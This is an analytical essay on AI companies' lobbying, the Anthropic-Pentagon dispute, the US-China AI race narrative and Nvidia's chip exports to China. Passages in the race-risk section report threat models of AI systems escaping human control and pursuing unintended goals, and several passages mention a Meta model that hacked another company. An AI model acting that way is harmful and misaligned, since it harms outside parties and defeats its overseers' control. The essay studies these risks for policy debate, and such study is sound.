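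Zuckerberg himself explains why a company and its country have different interests in market concentration. He writes that if only one business had superintelligence, it would outcompete all the others, and the market would be less dynamic and prosperity less widely shared. But any company would profit from being that business. The United States could lead the world in AI with one dominant developer or with several that compete on price, and most Americans would be better off with several.

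Wilson's company also had mostly American shareholders. Japan's SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX own parts of OpenAI, and the sovereign funds of Qatar and Singapore invested in Anthropic in 2025, so some of the profit from American leadership will go abroad. In a staff memo that Wired reported in July 2025, Amodei accepted that taking money from the Gulf would probably enrich dictators. He wanted to seek it anyway because staying at the frontier would be much harder for Anthropic without it.

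None of this shows that the two interests usually conflict. Faster permits for power plants may well serve both Meta and the country. But a company has to make that case for each policy, because being American and important doesn't prove that its interests match the country's.

### The right to decline

The argument from conscience and contract applies even if the company is wrong. "We can choose to sell or not sell whatever we want," Amodei told CBS, adding that the government could use another contractor. He was invoking freedom of contract, which protects a refusal made for any lawful reason, including a bad one. In his written statement, he made a moral argument, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms.

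The freedom to decline is the stronger ground for giving companies a large say. When a company refuses work on moral grounds, it acts on the judgement of whoever controls it, because it does not have a conscience in the way a person does. Employees and investors may think it refuses too much or too little. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026 because he thought that both his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Strover's *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* (2026) says that OpenAI's lead robotics researcher resigned over the company's Pentagon contract. A company that refuses withdraws the work of thousands of people, which no employee can do by resigning alone.

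Companies also disagree about what is right. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska argue that engineers have a duty to help defend the country that made their success possible. On that view, Anthropic's refusal was a moral failure. Strover, who teaches communication at the University of Texas, doubts that either side in such disputes is a hero. She points out that Palantir, whose business depends heavily on surveillance, has built Claude into its products. She also notes that when communications companies have clashed with the government, they have usually been negotiating the terms on which they could make money.

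Her doubts affect how much credit Anthropic deserves, but they don't remove its right to decline. That right lets a company withhold its product and say why, but it doesn't entitle the company to shape export policy or to stop the government from buying the same thing elsewhere. It therefore supports a much smaller say for companies than the arguments from knowledge and shared interest would.

### What directors owe, and to whom

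The law gives companies more freedom to forgo profit than people on both sides sometimes assume. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, and these duties don't require them to consider the national interest. Courts seldom second-guess an informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it, so a board may turn down a profitable contract if it can connect the refusal to the company's long-term value, for example through its reputation or its ability to recruit. Directors may not break the law to increase profit, or openly run an ordinary corporation for some purpose other than its stockholders' benefit.

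Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The law does not say how much weight each should get. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares. Public benefit status therefore protects directors who turn down money for the sake of the public, but it seldom compels them to do so. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it accepted a stricter rule that requires its directors to consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security.

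OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". The purpose in Anthropic's charter is likewise the long-term benefit of humanity. Neither is the same as the American national interest. A director who took either literally might favour sharing safety research with China when a president would rather keep it secret, or oppose a weapon that would help the United States at everyone else's expense. Some people will trust the companies more for that, but it is awkward for executives who tell Congress that their companies' goals and the nation's are the same.

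### Replies to the charge of having no mandate

When a CBS interviewer asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he answered "No one. Honestly, no one." Fortune (2025) reports that he also said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and called for regulation. Lehane similarly concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks, and wants democratically accountable standards to replace those rules. This is a good reply, since someone has to decide what a model may do until Congress acts, but it would be less convincing from a company that worked to weaken or delay the law it was asking for.

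Altman replies that AI companies should defer to the government. In March 2026 he wrote that he was "terrified" of AI companies behaving as if they were more powerful than the government, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). In the same exchange, however, he promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution. The company's contract with the Pentagon goes further, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so the military must follow them when using OpenAI's systems even if the rules later change. If OpenAI's reading is correct, its limits would remain even if a future Congress loosened the law. Altman defers to elected government in principle, but he has kept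 much the same kind of private limit as Amodei.

Huang gives the simplest answer by promising to comply. He made that promise in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Trying to Best Serve Chinese Market Despite US Export Controls* (2025) and later repeated it to the senators. Nvidia then needs no mandate, because it claims only to give advice and obey the law.

Zuckerberg rejects the choice between companies and governments. He objects to letting "a small set of experts" decide what is best for humanity, and would give everyone a powerful AI system so that people could decide for themselves. He says Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them. But he controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace those directors. Users' control over their own AI systems also doesn't let them choose for others, such as the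 company that Meta's model hacked, or decide as individuals whether the United States should sell chips to China.

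## The case for trusting neither, and the case against thinking in terms of rivalry

Zuckerberg would leave the decision to individuals rather than to companies or governments. Other writers trust neither and want outside institutions to check both. Still others object that the question assumes a country's main interest in AI is beating a rival.

### Outside checks on both

Days after the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with OpenAI, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* that neither deserved the public's confidence. They say the leading models are so alike that users prefer the best one to a lower-ranked one only about six times in ten. A company's reputation therefore matters a great deal, and Anthropic presents itself as the trustworthy supplier, so refusing the Pentagon may have been worth more to it than the contract.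 They call the refusal "primarily posturing", since Anthropic had willingly signed a $200 million deal with the Pentagon and another with Palantir. The Pentagon, they argue, buys products that kill people and can reasonably ask for ones that suit its needs.

Sanders and Schneier are guessing about Anthropic's motives, because a sincere refusal would have brought the same publicity. But their argument doesn't depend on the guess. A company with good commercial reasons to take a stand today may have good reasons to drop it next year, and the public has no say in either decision. So they look to the law for protection. They argue that people who find mass surveillance or autonomous weapons unacceptable should seek new legal limits on what the military may do, and that people who dislike seeing the government bully a supplier should seek stronger procurement law. This is close to Rozenshtein's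 conclusion that Congress should write the rules, though he bases it on the authority of elected bodies rather than on distrust of both parties to the contract.

Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes the gap that such laws would fill. Contract negotiators, rather than legislatures or international bodies, are deciding whether AI systems may kill without human oversight. Binding treaties cover nuclear technology, aviation and research on pathogens, but the international agreements on AI are voluntary. Altman supported Rosen's complaint about haste when he admitted that OpenAI's deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and began amending it. Contract limits can also come too late. The military reportedly still used Anthropic's models in the strikes on Iran that weekend, despite the break with the company. Späth (2026), in *The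 Great AI Game*, reports that a Pentagon system running partly on Claude helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours.

Outside institutions could do several things that a contract can't. A law binds every supplier, so a department can't escape it by switching companies. A court can make the government justify its punishment of a supplier. Independent testers can examine a model, so Congress doesn't have to take Amodei's or Hegseth's word for how reliable it is. Reporters can publish terms that both parties would rather keep quiet, and a public backlash led Altman to revisit his contract. None of these checks can determine how much money or speed the country should give up for safety. The public should deliberate on that, for instance through an assembly of randomly chosen citizens who hear evidence from all sides before they advise the legislature.

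The obvious objection is that all this is slow. The treaties that Chatham House admires took decades of diplomacy, while AI developers replace their models within months. But a slow check can still work if the rule is already in place. Suppose a law forbids the military from using an AI system to choose targets until an independent tester has approved it. Delay then holds back whoever wants to use the system, whereas without the law it helps whoever has already deployed it. This works only for uses that legislators can foresee, and Michael complained that he could not foresee them. It is also a bad idea if the delay is itself dangerous, as people who believe in a race with China think.

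Industry can also capture the institutions that are supposed to check it. The term "regulatory capture" usually describes a regulator that comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, but legislatures and the press can be captured in a similar way. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI, and Meta set up two funds of its own. Transformer also discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, has funded work at two think tanks that shaped American chip policy and a program that placed AI fellows in congressional offices, and that it once gave $30 million to OpenAI.

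Five institutions are harder to capture than one, as defenders of outside checks can argue, but only if the five get their money and staff from different places. When a think tank, a congressional fellow and a news outlet all depend on one foundation, a senator who hears the same warning from all three may mistake it for independent confirmation, even though the foundation may be entirely right.

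### Being trusted and being trustworthy

Polls suggest that Americans are uneasy about the AI industry. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece hostile to AI companies, cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from autumn 2026 in which three in four Americans felt that the companies do too little to prevent their products from seriously harming society. It also cites a March 2026 Pew finding that 50% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Both figures measure worry, and a worried person might want stricter laws, better companies or no AI at all. The YouGov/Economist poll that Wiblin cites, in which respondents favoured company limits on military use, comes closer to measuring whom people trust.

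These results are compatible, because someone can think AI companies are careless and still want them to be able to refuse the Pentagon. But the polls had different questions and different respondents, so they can't show how many Americans hold both opinions.

Even a perfect poll would measure only whether the public trusts an institution, not whether the institution deserves it. That depends on whether it is good at the task, tells the truth about it, and would keep its promises even when breaking them would benefit it. Public trust often doesn't match these qualities. Chatham House notes that downloads of Claude rose after the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic had evidently won some people's confidence, or at least their business, but the downloads are no evidence that it deserved either, and if Sanders and Schneier are right, Anthropic refused in order to win that confidence. Conversely, an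 agency that tests models carefully but in secret may deserve more trust than it gets.

Trustworthiness also varies with the task. Anthropic knows more about Claude's reliability than about Beijing's intentions, and a poll about "trust in AI companies" would not separate the two. Polls can help a government learn which arrangements the public will tolerate, but it needs the tests, audits and court records that outside checks produce to learn which arrangements are safe.

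### The race as a fiction

Supporters of the race narrative say the United States cannot accept checks that slow it down. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance through AI "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". Amadori, Behrens and colleagues quote his argument at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) and set out the theory behind the race story.

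According to the theory, once AI systems can do most AI research, progress speeds up, and whoever reaches that point first pulls further ahead every month. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that no rival can match. Eventually it can easily disarm its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons, and stay dominant permanently. Anyone who believes all of this has a strong reason to race, whatever the risk.

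Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader lock in its advantage. But he objects that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost nobody outside the West describes AI in these terms. He says the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies. He adds that many people who promote the story of a race with China stand to gain from it. Their interest doesn't refute the story, just as Nvidia's profits don't refute Huang's argument. Whether the story is fiction depends on what China is trying to do.

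He also thinks it is dangerous for governments to disagree about the stakes. He suggests that nuclear deterrence might not have worked if the leaders on each side had had very different ideas of how much nuclear weapons could destroy. If American officials think superintelligence will decide the course of the century and Chinese officials think it is a fantasy, each side will misread what the other does.

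### Three dangers of racing

Even if China is not racing, an American sprint could persuade it to start. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers that would follow: being overtaken, war, and the loss of human control over AI.

They say that the United States could be overtaken in a race, since at most one country can win and an American victory isn't guaranteed. This alone is a weak reason not to race, because a country that declines to race can be overtaken too. It is a stronger reason if China is not yet trying to win, because American racing would then push China to compete in earnest.

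AI competition could lead to war in several ways. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides may enter a confrontation expecting to win. And a state that sees its rival about to gain a permanent advantage may decide to strike while it can. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this last possibility, because they think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But they worry about what happens if the research stops looking harmless, and they note that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the United States and China already risk a war.

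Loss of control has no precedent in earlier arms races. AI systems far more capable than people would pursue goals that nobody intended, and nobody could stop them. Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race favours whoever skips the safety work. Racing also encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research harder. If each developer judges for itself what is safe, the least cautious one determines the risk for everybody.

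Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He wanted the United States to build a large lead and use part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes both that China would not attack before the lead became decisive and that Washington would use the lead for safety, in which they think the Trump administration has shown little interest. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and in practice the answer seemed to be that more is always better, in which case the lead would never be used for safety.

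### What China is aiming at

Much of the American debate about China takes place among people who know little about it. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes that people in the AI industry have often told him they are not experts on China before defending an American strategy that depends on what China will do. The evidence about what China will do is mixed, and a domestic plan that Chinese officials must carry out deserves more weight than a speech to foreign guests.

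China's main domestic plan is the AI Plus initiative of August 2025. Transformer reports that it does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across the economy. OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* gives the targets as 70% uptake of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, which summarises a Foreign Policy article, says it is unclear what those percentages measure. Even so, a government that sets itself targets for uptake is pursuing something other than a single breakthrough.

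The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention the goal that AI Plus leaves out, saying that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any one approach, and adds that the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" than to Silicon Valley's near-mythical AGI.

The same is true of policy on computing power. China is short of advanced chips, so a state determined to reach superintelligence first would probably concentrate them in one or two large projects. Transformer found no concerted move to do this by the spring of 2026. In October, the Communist Party and the cabinet issued guidelines that put slightly more emphasis on the frontier. According to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*, the guidelines call for breakthroughs in AI theory,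 more computing power and the use of a state-led "new nationwide system" for core technologies. But they also warn against blind investment and threaten to hold officials responsible for large losses, which would be unusual in a crash programme.

The spending figures are harder to interpret. Amadori and colleagues cite a 1 trillion yuan commitment announced by the Bank of China, but it covers robotics as well as AI. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI, but that comparison leaves out China's tech giants. OhmyNews reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is raising its capital spending to as much as $70 billion, nearly half of Meta's budget for 2026, and that Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter was up 176% on a year earlier. Much of ByteDance's hardware may go to serving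 customers, since use of its chatbot almost tripled in the first half of 2026, but the company could still use some of it to train larger models.

The strongest evidence against the fiction thesis comes from Chinese developers. Derek Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to be devoted to building AGI. Liang was speaking privately, which makes his remarks a more credible guide to his aims, although his audience was investors. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese firms are more serious about AGI and self-improving AI than most observers believe, but called himself an outlier. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in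 superintelligence. Many Chinese scientists also expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. A country that expects this has less reason to fear that a rival's sudden leap will decide the competition.

Chinese leaders have spent 2026 rejecting the idea of an AI race. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, said that AI must stay under human control and should not be "a solo performance by a single country". In November Premier Li Qiang warned against a "digital iron curtain", according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026). These statements are easy to make and suit China's interests. When Xi objects to "overstretching the national security concept", he is describing the reasoning behind American chip controls, which he would like to see lifted.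 Beijing also did not take the opportunity when American executives called for a slowdown in September. A foreign ministry spokesman instead warned against "fear-mongering", in People's Daily's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

An article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, is more informative because Party officials read it. In November it warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, jacquesthibs reports. The article weakens the claim that only Westerners take superintelligence seriously. But it did not call for slowing down, and leaders who believe in an intelligence explosion might respond by seeking limits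 or by trying to reach it first.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis fits the Chinese state of 2025 well but Chinese companies in late 2026 rather badly. It also understates how competitive Beijing is more broadly. Edelman told Brookings that in the United States the race serves largely to justify policies after the fact, whereas in China it is more "baked into the dynamic". The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two real and barely controlled races, one among companies and one between the superpowers. However, no public evidence shows a Chinese state programme to reach superintelligence before the United States.

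### Dangerous without the same goal

The best reply to the fiction thesis is that most of this is true but doesn't matter much, because a rival can do great harm without wanting what the United States wants.

Military power is the clearest example. An Atlantic Council analyst says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army hopes to gain an advantage by using AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Faster decision-making does not require superintelligence. Späth reports that in American tests, a 20-person targeting cell using an AI system matched the work of a 2,000-person cell in the Iraq war. Even if China cared only about using existing AI, it could apply the same methods in a war over Taiwan.

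A country that follows closely also gets dangerous models without having raced for them. People's worries about the strongest American model will apply to a Chinese one about six months later, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Most Chinese developers release their best models for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them. Chorzempa adds that Chinese laboratories see alignment and security as hard problems that American companies are solving, and expect to borrow the results. A follower with that attitude may be less prepared than the leader for what its own models can do.

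Sheehan accepts part of this reply. He told Derek Thompson that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing ahead regardless of what the other does, but they would both be better off if they held back. He doubts that superintelligence would give either country a decisive advantage. He says nuclear security specialists find it very hard to believe that AI could simply cancel an enemy's deterrent.

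The reply justifies measures such as military preparation, better protection of American models and perhaps limits on chip sales. It supports much less strongly the claim that American developers must go faster and with fewer rules. If China keeps up by following, faster American progress also gives China, and everyone who downloads Chinese models, the next dangerous capability sooner. Speed would make sense if the lead grew large enough to be decisive, but that argument relies on the theory that Sheehan doubts.

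Treating China as dangerous does not rule out cooperation either. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and they think it could similarly share methods for keeping AI under control with China. So far the two governments have done less. Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that neither government put the agreement in a written statement.

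## Whether company warnings follow the evidence or the business

American companies had been warning Washington about Chinese AI for years before Trump and Xi discussed it. Most often, they have claimed that domestic regulation would give China the lead. Legislators need to know whether that is true, but a company that dislikes a proposed law has reason to say it even if it is false.

### One warning, many requests

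Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competition in April 2018, when they questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind, Transformer reports. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, adds that Zuckerberg's talking points for the hearing included a reply to calls to break up Facebook, which was that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies.

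According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This episode is more damaging than Zuckerberg's testimony because Altman made a specific factual claim to the people best equipped to check it.

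Military suppliers made a similar case for spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Officials, including Mark Esper, the secretary of defence in 2019, used the same language. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found that the argument's loudest advocates were mostly technology companies and the defence establishment. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how the argument grew from a case against regulation into one for state help with infrastructure.

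In 2024 California considered SB 1047, the first American bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their representatives. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so what the testing would have cost is unknown.

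Companies gave their fullest warnings in March 2025, when they advised the White House on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and cites it to support every proposal, according to Transformer. The table shows what five companies warned of and asked for. The entries for OpenAI and Google, and most of Anthropic's, come from submissions that Abiri quotes. The entries for Meta and Nvidia, and Anthropic's request for chip controls, come from the companies' wider lobbying, as described by Transformer.

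| Company | Warning | Request | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030"; state AI laws could undermine national security | A voluntary federal partnership instead of a patchwork of state rules; looser copyright limits on training data; faster data centre building; more government use of AI | Lower legal costs, cheaper data, more computing power and a large customer |
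| Google | Policy decisions will settle a "global AI competition" | A federal law overriding state laws on frontier models | One set of rules, probably lighter than California's |
| Meta | State laws will slow innovation and let China surge ahead (through the American Edge Project, a group it funds) | No patchwork of state laws | Fewer limits on its products |
| Anthropic | China is building powerful AI with military uses; a shortage of energy may force developers abroad | Tighter chip controls; government testing of models; more power; fewer barriers to rapid deployment | Weaker Chinese competitors and faster growth |
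| Nvidia | Export controls are "misguided" and weaken America's position | Freedom to sell its chips widely | Revenue from China |

All five companies describe the same rival, and each concludes that beating it requires something the company lacks. That looks suspicious, but an honest company might do the same, because a developer knows its own bottlenecks better than anyone else's. If electricity really is what limits American AI, a sincere developer would ask for it. The requests that have less to do with China are harder to excuse. OpenAI's copyright proposal, for instance, might speed up American models, but it would also shift money from American authors and publishers to an American company, so OpenAI would want it even if China did not exist.

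*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, is the most direct study of how the industry has used the race narrative. The researchers traced the narrative through advertisements, white papers and congressional testimony, and compared it with the policies companies were seeking at the time. They found that it has been used to support export controls, military contracts and deregulation in turn. Under Biden, it was used to justify keeping chips from China, on the theory that whoever reached AGI first would dominate. Under Trump, officials who doubted that AGI was near used it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible. Because the narrative has been used to justify both withholding chips and selling them, it does very little to settle which policy is right.

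The history also casts some doubt on the idea that Silicon Valley persuaded Washington to race China on AI. According to a Wired report that Transformer cites, the export controls of October 2022 came largely from a few officials with backgrounds in think tanks and research on existential risk. Nvidia lost much of its Chinese business as a result. Cases in which companies invoked China can show that the argument was useful to them, but not how many of them disbelieved it. Transformer acknowledges in its summary that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

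The authors have connections of their own. Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer, and the co-author who wrote the summary is a resident journalist at the Tarbell Center. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds the Tarbell Center and is concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. A finding that companies exaggerate the race to avoid regulation suits a funder that worries about unregulated AI. But the summary also names the foundation's grantees among those who spread the race theory under Biden, and that claim is more credible because it is awkward for the funder.

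### Three things that must be true

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, tests the warning without asking who benefits from it. He calls the policy it supports the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules now to win and plans to fix any problems later. He argues that this makes sense only if three premises hold: a temporary burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and winning brings more security than hasty development takes away.

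Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. On a popular site where users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing to quickly falling costs, developers publishing many of their models, and researchers taking what they know to new employers.

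These figures exaggerate the convergence, because scores bunch together once most models can answer nearly all the questions on a test. The eight-month gap the Commerce Department measured in 2026 is more informative. Späth also finds that open models keep closing the distance to the frontier within months, but he thinks the future depends on whether leading firms can stop others from copying their work cheaply.

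The lead in hardware has lasted longer. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba sought permission to buy roughly 950,000 American chips in the six months to May 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that in November the Chinese developer Moonshot had to cancel a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips after the United States restricted Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres. Four years after the first controls, leading Chinese companies evidently still badly wanted American chips. Abiri is therefore too quick to conclude that controls do little to preserve a lead. But the hardware lead doesn't help the companies' case against regulation, since America would keep it even if the law required developers to test their models.

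Abiri's evidence on the burden of regulation comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision, which cut their authorisation time by 40%. A review of 58 studies found that environmental regulation tends to encourage innovation. The US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave it money and deadlines. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank banking law, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

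The drug example weakens his argument, because a review of 9.9 months is fast for a medicine but longer than America's eight-month lead over China in AI. His account of China raises the same problem. He notes that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, as evidence that Beijing regulates too. But he also argues that regulation need not slow anyone down, since most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard. Both may be true, in which case the delay depends on how well the regulator runs its process, and a badly run one could use up most of the American lead.

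OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill on safety reports in 2026, which suggests that they expected its rules to burden them little. Large developers, however, can afford compliance costs that might bankrupt a start-up. Zuckerberg's warning in August 2026 about a delay of "even a month" is harder to reconcile with the measured gap, because a month's delay would still leave the United States about seven months ahead.

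When a lead is short, each month of delay is more serious because it uses up a larger share of the lead. A short lead is also less valuable, because the rival soon has the same capability. Companies tend to mention the first effect, while Abiri stresses the second. How much each effect matters depends on what a country can do with eight months, which Abiri covers in his remaining premise.

Some of the 2026 evidence favours speed. The AI targeting system that helped a 20-person cell match the work of 2,000 would be valuable in a war even if China had one a year later. A country that gets a powerful hacking model first can also use it to repair its own software before others attack it. But one of Meta's models hacked another company that summer, so a rushed system can harm people at home before any rival uses it. Abiri expects deregulation to worsen cyberattacks and disinformation in the near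 term, then put biological weapons within reach of more people, and eventually produce systems that nobody controls. His case is good for dangers from American models but weaker for dangers from foreign ones, because an American testing law would not stop a Chinese model from being used against American targets.

So the companies have not offered enough support for their general warning that regulation hands China the lead, though a narrower warning about one rule could still be right. Of the three premises, developers have special knowledge only of the one about how much regulation slows them. They can say how many engineers a safety report takes and how many weeks a test adds, and a regulator can ask to see those figures.

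### Nvidia, Anthropic and the Chinese market

The industry is divided over selling chips to China, which Nvidia says serves America and Anthropic says endangers it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) dates the decisive policy change to October 2022, when the Commerce Department moved from restricting particular firms to restricting the computing hardware behind frontier AI. In 2023, as officials considered tightening the rules, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, warned of a "permanent loss of opportunities" for American industry. She added that she expected no "immediate material impact" on the company, according to the Albany Herald's *Nvidia says US curbs on AI chip sales to China would cause*.

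Nvidia responded to the controls by designing weaker chips that complied with them. One of these, the H20, was poorly suited to training large models but very useful for inference, running a model once it is trained. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked H20 sales anyway, and Nvidia warned of a $5.5 billion charge. Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu* reports Huang's statements that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% since Biden took office, and that the bans had pushed Beijing to "aggressively invest" in its own supply chain. Huang then lobbied Trump in person. According to Phenomenal World (2025), it took this lobbying to persuade the president to drop the ban, which he did that July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

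In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25%. The chip was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*, and Democrats in Congress called the decision a huge mistake that would help China's military. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule limited sales to China to half the number of chips shipped to American customers and barred sales that would reduce American supply. It also required buyers to screen their own customers and an independent US laboratory to test the chips.

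Chips bound for China must first enter the United States, where the importer pays the government's share as a 25% tariff. Beijing reportedly worried that chips passing through American territory might acquire hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. If the sales were meant to make China depend on American technology, this way of collecting the government's share gave China another reason to avoid that dependence.

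Chinese permission mattered more than American permission. By May 2026 Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but they held back on their government's advice and Nvidia had delivered none. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. By then Chinese chips had taken much of the market, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, and each company had to keep most of the chips the US allowed it to buy outside mainland China.

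Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. This was about 2.2% of its data centre revenue, Business Today reports. At 25%, the government's share would be up to $600 million. That is a tiny sum in the federal budget, but it means the government earns money from sales whose safety its own department judges. In January Kessler defended the sales as good for "the American technology ecosystem", much as Huang did. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

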